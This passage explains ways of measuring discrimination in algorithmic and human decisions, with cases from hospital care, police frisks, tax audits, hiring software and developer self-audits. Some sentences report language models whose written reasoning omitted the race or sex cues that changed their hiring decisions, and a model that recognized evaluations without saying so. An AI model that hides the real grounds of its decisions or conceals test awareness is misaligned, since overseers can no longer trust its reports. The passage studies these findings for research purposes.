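A hospital could defend any of these targets as a measure of need, yet the last one nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

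Obermeyer and colleagues also report that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to an algorithm in advance, and it moved no sick white patients up from below the cut-off. The 26.7 percent figure is a better guide to what a working algorithm would achieve.

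The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a prediction target that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

### How adjusting for everything can hide the bias

Researchers who have real records often look for discrimination with a regression, which estimates the gap that remains between groups after adjusting for other recorded facts. If they leave out a fact that matters, such as experience, the result suffers from *omitted-variable bias*. They can also go wrong by including a fact that shouldn't matter. The law professor Ian Ayres calls this *included-variable bias*, and Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, explain it with his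 example, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

In that 1971 case, the US Supreme Court established that a rule can be unlawful because of its disparate impact. Duke Power had restricted Black employees at a plant in North Carolina to its lowest-paid department. When it ended that policy in 1965, it required them to have a high school diploma to transfer out. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school by 1960, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the better jobs satisfactorily. The Court found no demonstrable link between having a diploma and job performance, and ruled against the company even though it accepted that the company might not have intended to discriminate.

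A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have compared Black and white workers at Duke Power who had the same schooling. Much of the gap would have disappeared, because the diploma rule had caused it. At the delivery firm, the same adjustment removes the whole gap, because the software hires every applicant with a diploma and rejects every applicant without one, wherever they were born.

Statisticians can't solve this by leaving out every fact related to race. A diploma may matter in other jobs, and a postcode can contain relevant information as well as being a proxy for race. Ayres proposed including every fact but limiting the weight of each to what the employer or lender could justify. Jung and colleagues object that such limits are hard to determine and defend.

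### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues instead combine all the facts into a single number, the chance of the outcome that would justify the decision. They call this number *risk*, even when the outcome is a good one, such as being a productive employee. Their method, *risk-adjusted regression*, has three steps.

1. Estimate each person's risk, R = Pr(W = 1 | X). Here *W* is 1 if the person has the relevant outcome, such as carrying a weapon, and *X* is the information available to the decision-maker.
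2. Estimate how decisions depend on risk and group membership, and on nothing else:

   Pr(A = 1 | C, R) ≈ Σⱼ βⱼ · 1(C = j) + β_R · R

*A* is 1 if the decision-maker takes the action, such as a search, and *C* is the person's group. The term 1(C = j) is 1 for members of group *j* and 0 for everyone else. The disparity for group *j* is dⱼ = βⱼ − β₁, its chance of the action minus that of a reference group at the same risk.
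3. Calculate how much the disparity could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

A diploma affects the result only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. At the delivery firm it predicts nothing, so every applicant has the same 50 percent chance of being a good driver. The disparity for immigrants is then 30 − 60 = −30 percentage points.

### Police frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may *frisk* someone they have stopped, by patting down the outer clothing, if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people.

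A regression that adjusted for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk reduced these gaps from 13–14 percentage points to 3–4. To adjust for risk instead, the researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to predict who had a weapon. They used it to estimate the risk for everyone stopped in the next two years, including people the police had not frisked. At the same estimated risk, officers frisked Black and Hispanic people about 15 percentage points more often than white people.

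The full adjustment hid most of this gap because the police forms included items such as "furtive movements". These items were poor predictors of weapons, but officers recorded them at different rates for different races. Adjusting for risk made the gap larger than the raw gap because white people stopped by police were more likely to be armed. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of the article, gives the figures as 2.7 percent for white people, 1.5 percent for Black people and 1.7 percent for Hispanic people.

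The earlier version also simulates 10 million stops under a rule that ignores race. The chance of a frisk depended only on the other recorded facts, so changing a person's race would have made no difference. The regression that adjusted for all those facts correctly showed no effect of race. Yet the odds of being frisked (the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk) were 1.6 times as high for Black people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people, as for equally risky white people. Risk-adjusted regression estimated both figures almost exactly. The real disparity in New York could therefore have arisen without any officer responding to race, although a federal court had found that the police did discriminate intentionally.

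### When the risk estimates are wrong

The simulation was an easy test because the artificial records contained almost everything that affected the decisions. Real officers notice things that they don't record. If they mostly frisk people who give suspicious answers, the people they frisk will be more dangerous than others whose recorded details are the same. A model trained only on frisks will then overestimate the risk for people who weren't frisked, and nobody can check its estimates for them because police don't learn whether a person they let go had a weapon.

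For this reason, Jung and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest disparity that would be possible if their estimates were wrong by a given average amount:

(1/n) Σᵢ |R̂ᵢ − Rᵢ| ≤ ε

where *n* is the number of stops, R̂ᵢ is the estimated risk for one person, Rᵢ is the true risk, and ε is the largest average error allowed.

To choose a realistic ε, they deleted 20 yes-or-no items about the circumstances of each stop, such as whether the person fitted a description, and re-estimated the risks. The new estimates differed from the old ones by an average of 0.7 percentage points, a large error when only 1.7 percent of frisks found a weapon. Even with errors of that size, the disparity would be at least 7.5 points for both groups. That minimum is half the original estimate but still about twice the gap from the full adjustment.

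That is good evidence of a real disparity, as long as anything officers noticed but left off the form mattered no more than the 20 deleted items. The forms are also an imperfect record of what officers knew, because officers filled them out after the stop and might have ticked a box to justify a frisk they had already made.

It is better to have outcomes for a random sample, as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency also audits some tax returns at random for research. From nearly 72,000 of these audits, the researchers could see how much tax people had underreported, including people the usual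 selection would have passed over.

### Choosing the outcome

Risk-adjusted regression can't determine which outcome justifies a decision. Researchers who applied it to the hospital's algorithm would find a large disparity if they defined risk as illness, but almost none if they defined it as next year's cost, because patients with the same predicted cost got about the same score. Defining risk as cost would give the test the same fault as the algorithm.

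The choice can even reverse the direction of a disparity. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of selecting whom to audit among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

| What the model predicted | Black claimants audited (%) | Other claimants audited (%) | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits | 2.84 | 1.09 | $5,952 |
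| All underreported tax | 0.45 | 1.71 | $10,164 |

Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, and these errors lead to overclaimed credits. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The IRS's actual audit rates, 3.00 percent for Black claimants and 1.04 percent for others, are close to those in the first row. The agency has described its main program for these audits as a search for overclaimed credits. Looking for all underreported tax would find more money per audit but cost more, because the agency spends about $370 to audit a claimant with substantial business income and $23 to audit any other claimant. Whether that saving justifies the racial gap is a question of policy.

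The police had a clearer aim, because a frisk is meant to find weapons. But they might also want to frisk low-risk people in high-crime areas to deter others. The earlier version of the New York study therefore also adjusted for police precinct and type of location. Black people still had about twice the odds of a frisk, while the figure for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6 times. When decision-makers have several aims that are hard to measure, as in college admissions, defining the outcome may be impossible.

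A single figure can also hide differences between levels of risk. New York police frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but frisked Black people more often among those at high risk. Which group fared worse overall depends on how one averages across risk levels.

### What each method measures

The same delivery firm can look unbiased or heavily biased, depending on who is compared with whom.

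| Method | Question | Immigrants' disadvantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the name or birthplace | Does the decision depend on this signal? | 0 |
| Compare selection rates | Does the firm hire a smaller share of immigrants? | 30 |
| Adjust for everything recorded | Does it treat applicants with the same records differently? | 0 |
| Adjust for risk | Does it treat equally promising applicants differently? | 30 |

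All four figures are correct. Selection rates and risk adjustment agree here because every applicant has the same chance of being a good driver. They can differ when risk varies between groups, as it did in New York, where the gap in frisks was wider after adjusting for risk.

Risk adjustment can also miss a bias that a paired test would find. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 85 percent, and uses race in the estimate because it improves accuracy. Two applicants with identical finances but different races might have estimates of 90 and 80 percent, so changing the race on the application would reverse the decision, which is a clear case of disparate treatment. But a risk-adjusted regression that used this estimate would find no disparity, because applicants with the same estimate always get the same decision.

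Jung and colleagues warn that language models used in hiring could produce large risk-adjusted disparities, because nothing in their training guarantees that their recommendations match how productive applicants would be. A paired test can't check this, since its invented applicants never do the job. Employers need performance records for real employees, which may be incomplete. The delivery firm has records only for drivers with diplomas, so it can't tell whether the applicants it rejected would have driven just as well. Duke Power's rule could be judged partly because people without diplomas were already doing the work. The delivery firm could get similar evidence by hiring a random sample of applicants without diplomas and comparing their driving with that of its other drivers.

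## Are algorithms easier to examine than human decision-makers?

An outsider with access to the delivery firm's software could discover its hiring rule in an afternoon by submitting the same application with and without a local diploma. Finding out how the firm's managers had chosen drivers in earlier years would be much harder, even though people usually reserve the term "black box" for algorithms. The managers might not remember or might not tell the truth, and they would notice if asked to judge the same applicant twice.

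Both views can be right, because people use "transparent" in at least four senses:

- A *readable mechanism* is one that a person can follow from the application to the decision. The delivery firm's rule (hire anyone with a diploma) is readable, but a large neural network is not.
- *Honest reasons* are a truthful account of what led to the decision.
- *Answers to "what if" questions* show whether the decision would have changed if some feature of the applicant had been different.
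- A *record of how the rule was made* shows what the developers told the software to predict, and from which data. At the delivery firm, it would show that the software predicts managers' choices instead of good driving.

An auditor can test a neural network on thousands of altered applications, even if its mechanism can't be read. A manager can give reasons for a decision, but she can't reliably say what she would have done with a different applicant.

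### The case for algorithms

The best-known argument that algorithms are easier to examine comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They discuss decisions such as hiring, lending and bail, which someone makes many times from recorded facts. They distinguish two programs that people tend to treat as one. The *screener* gives each applicant a score. The *trainer* produces the screener from past data, once developers have chosen an outcome to predict and the facts to predict it from. In outline, they reason that:

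1. A gap between groups can have innocent causes, so proving disparate treatment usually means establishing why the decision-maker chose as they did.
2. People may lie about their reasons, and often don't know them.
3. Nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, but nobody needs to.
4. An investigator can run the screener on altered cases and see which changes affect the decision.
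5. An investigator can also inspect the outcome, the data and the candidate inputs that the developers chose, and any discrimination must have entered through those choices or through the training.
6. So discrimination by an algorithm is easier to prove than discrimination by a person, if the developers keep all these materials and investigators can examine them.

One of their examples is a firm that prefers white salespeople because its customers buy more from them. This is disparate treatment under US law, even though the preference is profitable. If a manager makes the hiring decisions, a rejected applicant may need a confession or an incriminating memo to prove discrimination. If a screening algorithm makes them, her lawyers can check whether it had access to applicants' race. If it did not, they can use the training data and the algorithm itself to investigate whether it learned the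 customers' preference some other way.

The argument depends on the condition in its last step. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. In a shorter article, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Sunstein (2020) and the same colleagues also accept that algorithms as people now use them can increase the risk of discrimination. If a firm deletes its training data and refuses all tests, a rejected applicant has no manager to question and cannot test the software.

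Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* notes that companies may resist keeping and opening such records because of the cost and to protect trade secrets. On cost, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, US law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. This law is a good precedent for requiring expensive record-keeping, but a weaker one for making a company show its product to people who are suing it.

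### How well people know their own reasons

Most of the evidence that people misjudge their own reasons comes from psychology. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. The researchers tried every way they could think of to ask participants why they had not helped, but the participants kept insisting that the presence of others had not influenced them.

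*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment on "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Neither experiment involved a manager rejecting a job applicant. A recruiter who scores every applicant on a written form probably knows her reasons better than one who relies on impressions. Some people also admit to prejudice, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite a survey in which 28 percent of white Americans said it was acceptable to discriminate when selling a home. But the experiments show that a manager's sincere denial is weak evidence that race or sex played no part.

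Peters accepts that people often misdescribe their past decisions, but argues that giving a reason also changes what they do next. Suppose a manager says she rejected an applicant for lacking a safety certificate. Even if that was not her real reason, she has committed herself to it, and she may apply the same standard to the next applicant to be consistent. Her explanation then helps others predict her decisions. This is an advantage of human reasons over software-generated explanations, though Peters claims only that it sometimes applies. But it doesn't help the first applicant find out why the manager rejected him.

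### Proof in many cases and proof in one

Investigators can detect human discrimination without asking anyone for reasons. Correspondence audits send employers matched applications, and Kline and colleagues used them to detect discrimination by individual companies. If researchers have good records of outcomes, they can also apply the risk-adjusted method of Jung and colleagues to both human and algorithmic decisions. It is therefore too strong to call human decisions opaque if that means nobody can detect bias in them.

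Investigators can test a single decision for bias much more accurately when an algorithm made it than when a person did. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that death sentences were more common when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge because the figures did not prove discrimination in his own case. Small employers present a similar problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired ten people for a job in five years and could plausibly have considered 20 qualifications. An investigator would have almost no chance of finding a hired applicant who matched a rejected one on all 20.

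An investigator can resubmit a rejected application to software with only the name changed. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, the second result shows whether the name made the difference for that applicant. This is the main advantage of investigating algorithms rather than people, because an employer cannot judge the same applicant again as if for the first time.

The answer is less definite when the output varies. Suppose a language model rejects an application in 60 of 100 runs under the applicant's own name and in 40 of 100 under another. Her name appears to have raised her risk of rejection by half. But her actual rejection came from a single run, and she might have been rejected in that run under the other name too. The investigator can tell her the odds under each name, which nobody could get from a human manager, but cannot tell her for certain that her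 name was the cause.

### What rerunning a system requires

Anyone can read the code of a simple algorithm, such as the delivery firm's, and determine what it will do. Kleinberg and colleagues call this mathematically impossible, which is too strong if they mean every algorithm. The underlying theorem rules out only a single method that works for all possible programs. For a large neural network, though, their claim is right in practice, and an investigator has to run the system. Peters notes that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants developers to use readable models in place of black boxes, and thinks such models may not always be less accurate.

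Examining an algorithm's decision requires access to the version that made it. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to systems whose training algorithm, resulting screening algorithm and data are fixed and stored. They exclude services such as web search and online advertising, where new data arrive constantly and companies may not keep enough to reconstruct the system as it was at a given moment. They suggest that new laws could require companies to store more.

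Language models fit the argument less well than the scoring models that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. An employer typically rents a model from a developer, who may change or retire it, as OpenAI did between the two salary experiments by Keita and colleagues. The employer would also have to keep the exact prompt, the model's settings and any company text it added, since a few sentences of such text created a racial gap in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks.

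Records of how a language model was made are also less informative about hiring. A developer who trains a scoring model has to specify an outcome, such as sales or length of employment, and investigators can ask whether that choice was reasonable. The developer of a general-purpose language model trains it to predict text and then adjusts how it responds, perhaps without ever defining a productive employee. The closest thing to a stated objective is the employer's prompt, which might be only "choose the best candidates".

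People may also override the software. Suppose it recommends 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for interview, and managers then remove 20 of those women and 5 of those men. The final impact ratio is 30/45, or 0.67, but an audit of the software alone would find no difference in selection rates. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that, with proper records, investigators can see exactly when people overrode the algorithm. Here, the records would show which candidates the managers removed, but investigators trying to find out why would face the same difficulties as with any other human decision.

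### Inspecting how the rule was made

Kleinberg and colleagues also give a formula for tracing where a gap in scores came from. For any measure *v*, let D(*v*) be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

where *f* is applicants' true productivity, *g* is the outcome the developers chose to predict, *h* is the score that the recorded facts would ideally give, and *t* is the score the software actually gives. (The original notation also shows that *h* and *t* use only part of the information about each person.) The first term is the real difference in productivity, which may itself result from unequal schools or other disadvantages. The three terms in brackets are the gaps added by the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training.

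Suppose the groups differ by 2 points in true productivity but by 5 in managers' ratings, which the developers use as the outcome. An ideal score based on the recorded facts would differ by 6 points, and the software's scores differ by 6.5. The choice of outcome therefore added 3 points to the gap, the inputs added 1, and the training added 0.5.

The formula always balances because its middle terms cancel, but filling it in is difficult. Managers' ratings exist only for people the firm hired, and true productivity may not be recorded anywhere. If the true difference were zero instead of 2, the choice of outcome would account for 5 points of the gap instead of 3, even though the firm's files would be the same.

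Incomplete records can also hide the original discrimination. In an example from the same article, a manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interview badly. If interview performance is related to job performance, an algorithm trained on the firm's employees will underestimate women. Even an investigator with every stored file might not discover the manager's discrimination, because nobody recorded how the interviews went.

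Other faults are easier to find. An investigator with the same data can train a new model and see whether it predicts the chosen outcome much better than the firm's, which would suggest that the firm trained its model badly or tampered with the training. The investigator can also train the system on invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than white ones. If the resulting screener still favors white applicants by a wide margin, something in the trainer probably disadvantages Black applicants. Neither check would have exposed the problem with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, because it predicted cost well. Investigators could have found that problem by asking why the developers chose cost.

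The developers' answer can be evidence. A firm may say it chose punctuality as the outcome because it values punctuality most, but its old performance reviews and promotions may show otherwise.

Investigators can also compare the results of different decision rules. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students. They kept the share of admitted students with a college grade average below 2.75 at 14 percent. An algorithm that did not use race admitted a class that was 7 percent Black, and one that used race admitted a class that was 19 percent Black. Test scores and other predictors related differently to college grades in the two groups, so the algorithm without race made inaccurate predictions for many Black students. The sample of Black students was small, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Harvard's admissions would now be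 an obstacle to using race this way. Still, an admissions committee could not choose from the same applicants again under a different rule and measure the effects of each rule this precisely.

### A model's stated reasons

Developers often add a second program to explain the decisions of a neural network that has no readable mechanism. One such program, LIME, makes small changes to an input, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the network near that case. In an example Peters cites, LIME explains a diagnosis as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". This explanation is inferred from the network's inputs and outputs, and it may be wrong. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the network perfectly would be equivalent to it, which would make the network unnecessary.

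A language model can write out reasons for its decisions, much as a manager can, but they can be just as incomplete. In the 2025 hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for résumés where changing those cues reversed its decision. In the UK tests that IAPS cites, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, usually recognized that it was being evaluated but seldom said so. That result concerns test recognition, not hiring, and a model may recognize a test without changing its decision. Together, these results are good reason not to treat a model's failure to mention race as evidence that race had no effect.

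Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In some of Karvonen and Marks's tests, a model's racial gap disappeared when it had to reason before answering. If an employer normally asks for only a yes or no, an explanation requested later may describe a different process from the one that rejected the applicant. Peters, who wrote before today's language models, argued that AI explanations do not regulate later behavior as human reasons can. Reasons that a model writes before answering may influence that answer, but they will not affect how it judges the next applicant if it keeps no memory of them.

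An auditor can test a model's stated reasons directly, but not a manager's. If the stated reason for rejecting Jamal is that he had only two years of experience, the auditor can change the application to five years and run it again. If the model still rejects him, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If it accepts him, experience did matter, and the auditor can then resubmit the original application under the name Greg to check whether the name mattered too.

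### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Some philosophers accept that algorithms are opaque but object to demanding more of them than of people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) criticizes a British parliamentary committee that wanted to keep AI out of decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the AI could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Nobody expects a judge to explain what happened in her brain. The paper cites a review of psychological and legal research which found that media coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, even though most try hard to be impartial. Appeal courts also have limited power to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

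Their positive proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining behavior by beliefs and desires instead of by physics or engineering. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision better than a description of her neurons would. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give explanations at a similar level. They borrow four kinds from Binns and colleagues, who had drawn them from research on interpretable models and legal commentary on EU data protection rules. For a car insurance quote, for example, such explanations would describe:

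- which factors raised or lowered the customer's predicted risk, and by roughly how much
- what share of drivers of the same age, sex or experience qualified for the cheapest price
- a similar past customer and what happened to her
- what would have changed the result, such as doing 10 percent or less of one's driving at night

These proposals are about explaining a decision to the person affected. They leave open how an investigator would find out whether the insurer discriminates.

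Psychological experiments support the suspicion that people overrate the transparency of human decisions. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Some participants gave their rating immediately, and others first had to explain the process in detail. Each of the three experiments had about 400 participants.

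| Decision | Decision-maker | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video job interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the decision process lowered participants' confidence that they understood it in every case, and more for people than for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think participants imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. In one experiment, telling participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending increased their confidence that they understood a judge, but not an algorithm. In another, the illusion of understanding a radiologist shrank when participants first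 described how they differed from one.

The ratings measure how well people feel they understand, not how well they actually do. Even after explaining the process, participants asked about a recruiter gave higher ratings than those asked about an algorithm, and recruiters may really be easier to understand. The ratings for algorithms also started lower, so they had less room to fall. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that it may be harmful to hold inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to higher standards than less accurate people. The Psychologist responds that "more accurate" is an important qualification that needs clear evidence in each field.

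In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give two arguments for requiring more transparency from algorithms than from people. The first is that some failures can be understood only by looking at a system's design. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the Boeing 737 Max's stability software, which pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, not just that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. The second argument is that people are more responsible for what algorithms do, because they design algorithms and can change them far more easily than they can change a brain.

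This argument is strong when the goal is to find and repair faults, including bias. A patient whom the hospital's algorithm passed over might have learned that her predicted costs were low. That was true, but it would not have revealed the bias to anyone who didn't know that the developers had used cost as a proxy for medical need.

Their second argument is that some systems cannot give the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues want. A network that recognizes dogs might rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that doesn't match any concept people have. Saying that the network would have labeled a picture a dog if one pixel had been blue explains nothing to a person, even if true, and the same change might make no difference in the next picture. The argument is weaker for a lender whose software uses income and missed payments, which everyone understands. It also matters less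 for detecting bias, because an auditor can change the name on an application and observe the effect without knowing how the network represents names.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody claimed algorithms had greater potential for transparency than people. Five months later, Kleinberg and colleagues made that claim about discrimination cases. Günther and Kasirzadeh make a similar claim about design, and argue that if people can make algorithms more transparent at reasonable cost, they have a default reason to do so. They also mention, without elaborating, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. An auditor can run software on a million invented applicants without wronging it, but could not experiment on a manager's mind in the same way.

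Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They also think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. One model may screen applicants for many employers, which raises the stakes. On their view, this justifies close scrutiny of the model, just as it would for a supreme court whose rulings bind a whole country.

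Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that this is not enough. Human minds evolved slowly and work in similar ways, so people know roughly what to expect from the parts of each other's minds they cannot see. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. No person, however opaque, would turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of how an AI might carry out an instruction disastrously. Hill also worries that AI will produce new kinds of racism and new ways to hide it.

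Some evidence from language models fits this view. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names, the reverse of the usual human pattern. An auditor who looked only for familiar human prejudices might miss this. But human bias is less uniform than Hill suggests. Kline and colleagues found large differences between companies, with some favoring men and others women. Hill's argument is best taken as a reason to test machines for a wider range of biases and to repeat the tests when a model changes.

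### What an affected person can learn

A rejected applicant may want to know how to succeed next time, whether the decision was correct, or whether the employer discriminated. An explanation can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that procedural fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on *justifiability*, meaning that an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. This would help an applicant who suspects a mistake. But a well-justified decision can still be discriminatory. If a job really does require three years of experience, an employer can justify rejecting Jamal, who has two, but the rejection may still be discriminatory if the same software accepts Greg, who also has two.

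The "what would have changed the result" explanation has the same weakness. An employer could truthfully tell Jamal that the software would have accepted him with five years of experience, and he could use that advice. But he would not learn that Greg needed only two. Someone would have to run the application under both names to find that out, and Jamal usually has no access to the software.

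## What developers learn and miss when they audit their own systems

Unlike Jamal, the company that built the software can rerun it with a different name as often as it likes. A *self-audit* is a test that a system's developer designs, runs or controls. Before a product goes on sale, usually only the developer can test it.

### The case for self-audit

Developers have the model's weights and training data, and often logs of how customers use the product, all of which outsiders lack. They can measure the probability of a yes as well as the final answer. They can also test a model before it is used to reject anyone, and repair or abandon it if it fails. Outside researchers found the bias in the hospital algorithm, but only the manufacturer could change what the product predicted.

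pymetrics (2023), a company that sells software for screening job applicants, compares an AI audit to the safety tests a new car must pass before anyone drives it. Few people would want carmakers to stop crash-testing their own cars. The dispute is about how much a developer's clean result proves.

The step from "we tested it and found no bias" to "it is not biased" requires four things to be true:

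1. The test could have detected the bias.
2. The developer measured the right kind of bias, at the level where the decisions are made.
3. The developer reported every relevant test, including those with bad results.
4. The version it tested is the one in use, and customers use it in the way the test assumed.

A test can fail the first condition because it is too small or because the model performs poorly. Software that picks candidates almost at random will hardly respond to their names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of résumé screening, calls this an "illusion of neutrality". A developer should therefore also check that its model can tell strong applicants from weak ones. The labels used to grade the model may be biased too. The same study cites work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination, in which hiring classifiers looked fair by the usual measures. After the researchers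 corrected the biased labels in the test data, a disparity of 10 percentage points remained, and in some conditions the measured discrimination reversed direction.

The second condition depends on the product. A name swap can't find the bias in the delivery firm's software. The risk-adjusted method of Jung and colleagues can, but it needs records of people's actual outcomes. An employer and its software supplier may be the only ones who have such records, which is another reason for self-audit. Averaging results over many jobs can also hide a bias in some of them.

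Selective reporting can make even good tests misleading. Suppose a test detects a real bias 70 percent of the time. A developer that runs it on five separate samples has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one result that shows no bias, which it can then publish. Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty, because employees who expect their product to be fair may look for faults in a test that it fails but not in one that it passes.

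The fourth condition is especially hard to meet for language models because employers write their own prompts. A developer that tested only a generic prompt would have missed the racial gaps Karvonen and Marks found.

Developers also have reasons not to search too thoroughly for bias. Discovering a bias can delay a product, put off customers and give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early published audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability.

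### Tests by Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write 70 scenarios in which someone needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, with "yes" always the favorable answer. They combined nine ages, three genders and five races to make 135 versions of each scenario, or 9,450 prompts in total, and measured the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer yes to each.

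Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and racial minorities, and was less favorable to people over 60. The effects were smaller when only a name signaled race and gender. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, greatly reduced the gaps. Anthropic released the prompts, so anyone can try them on a newer model. But it has since retired Claude 2.0, so nobody outside the company can rerun it to check the original figures.

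OpenAI studied a different situation, in which a chatbot knows the user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to the same request from users with different names. A second language model judged whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, so the researchers could use real conversations without having people read them, which no outsider could have done. On average, fewer than one answer in 1,000 reflected such a stereotype. Of the models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo produced these stereotypes most often, and they were most common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

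The judging model's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90 percent of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones, so the result for race is less reliable. OpenAI kept the conversations private but published the instructions it had used to give ChatGPT a user's name, so others can repeat much of the experiment with public prompts.

In late 2025, both companies published tests of political bias. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants, and had a model grade the answers for five faults, such as expressing a personal political opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI's GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

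OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and code. If 1 percent of answers were about politics and 1 percent of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01 percent, but someone who asked only about politics would get a biased answer 1 percent of the time.

Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and had a Claude model judge whether both sides got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 66 percent.

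Two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own on its test, which is some evidence that the company did not choose the test merely to win. But Anthropic also chose the topics, the definition of even-handedness and the judge. It released the prompts and grading instructions, so a skeptic can rerun the test with a different model as judge. GPT-5's score of 89 percent on this test doesn't contradict OpenAI's favorable account of the same model, because Anthropic compared the help given to two sides, while OpenAI looked for faults in single answers. Neither test covers hiring, so a model that argues both sides of a tax debate equally well could still prefer a job applicant named Greg to an equally qualified one named Jamal.

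### How pymetrics passed its audits

The best evidence on what self-audits can miss comes from pymetrics, because outside researchers later obtained its records. The company asks applicants to play short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from a general sample of players. The model then recommends applicants who play like the employees. Because it never receives an applicant's name or race, an auditor cannot test it by swapping names.

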